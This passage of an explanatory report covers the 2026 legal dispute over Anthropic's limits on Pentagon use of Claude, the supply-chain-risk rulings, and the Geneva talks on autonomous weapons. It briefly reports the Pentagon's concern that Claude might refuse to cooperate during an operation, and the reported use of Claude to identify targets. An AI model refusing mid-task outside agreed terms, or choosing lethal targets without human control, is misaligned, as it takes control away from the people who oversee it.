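A supplier can try to set its own limits on how its product is used. Anthropic's contract let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. That designation lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it.

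CNAS attributes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly to different views on how to handle unreliable models in the military. Anthropic worried about losing control to software that made lethal decisions without a person, and the Pentagon worried about losing it to a company that decided what military software would do in a war. The Pentagon told the court that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

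Two courts applied different laws and reached different results. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that it was invalid and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter.

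Retraining was central to the appeals ruling against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Whoever retrains a system can change what it does, so an army that buys a detector from a company depends on that company in the same way, though testing every new version would reduce that dependence.

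Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets by itself.

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by November, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the judges on November 18 to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

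Even if Anthropic wins, its terms are a weak safeguard for civilians. They bind only its customers, and the Pentagon can buy from another company. They also did not rule out software that helps people choose targets. Human Rights Watch notes that US forces reportedly used Claude with the Maven system to identify priority targets in Iran.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty could set limits for many armies at once. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

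Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia opposed it.

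On November 21 the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument and left its legal status open. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that she also described it as a glass half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. According to Anews, it wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

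Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already requires attackers to be able to foresee and limit the effects of their weapons, so an army that launches a drone without knowing how it will behave already risks breaking the law. A new treaty might add little, and it could ban systems that would have spared civilians. It would also not bind Russia, whose drones are the best-documented case, unless Russia joined.

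Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing duties are too general. Two armies can both claim to have taken feasible precautions, one after 300 trials and the other after 30,000. A treaty could set specific limits, such as a maximum search time or a ban on targeting people, so that courts would not have to decide after each death what was feasible. It could also influence states that stay outside it, although the record is mixed. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines made the mines much less acceptable, but the United States and Russia never joined, and Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia.

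The case for a treaty seems stronger on this point, because the law's general duties do not specify how much evidence an army needs before launch. But a treaty would need rules that outsiders can check. A drone that follows a pilot's chosen target and one that picks its own may differ only in software. Inspectors can tell from the wreck of a drone whether it had a radio, as Ukrainian investigators did with the V2U, but not how many trials its developers ran. A required abort link would therefore be easier to verify than a maximum error rate, unless states also agreed to open their test records.
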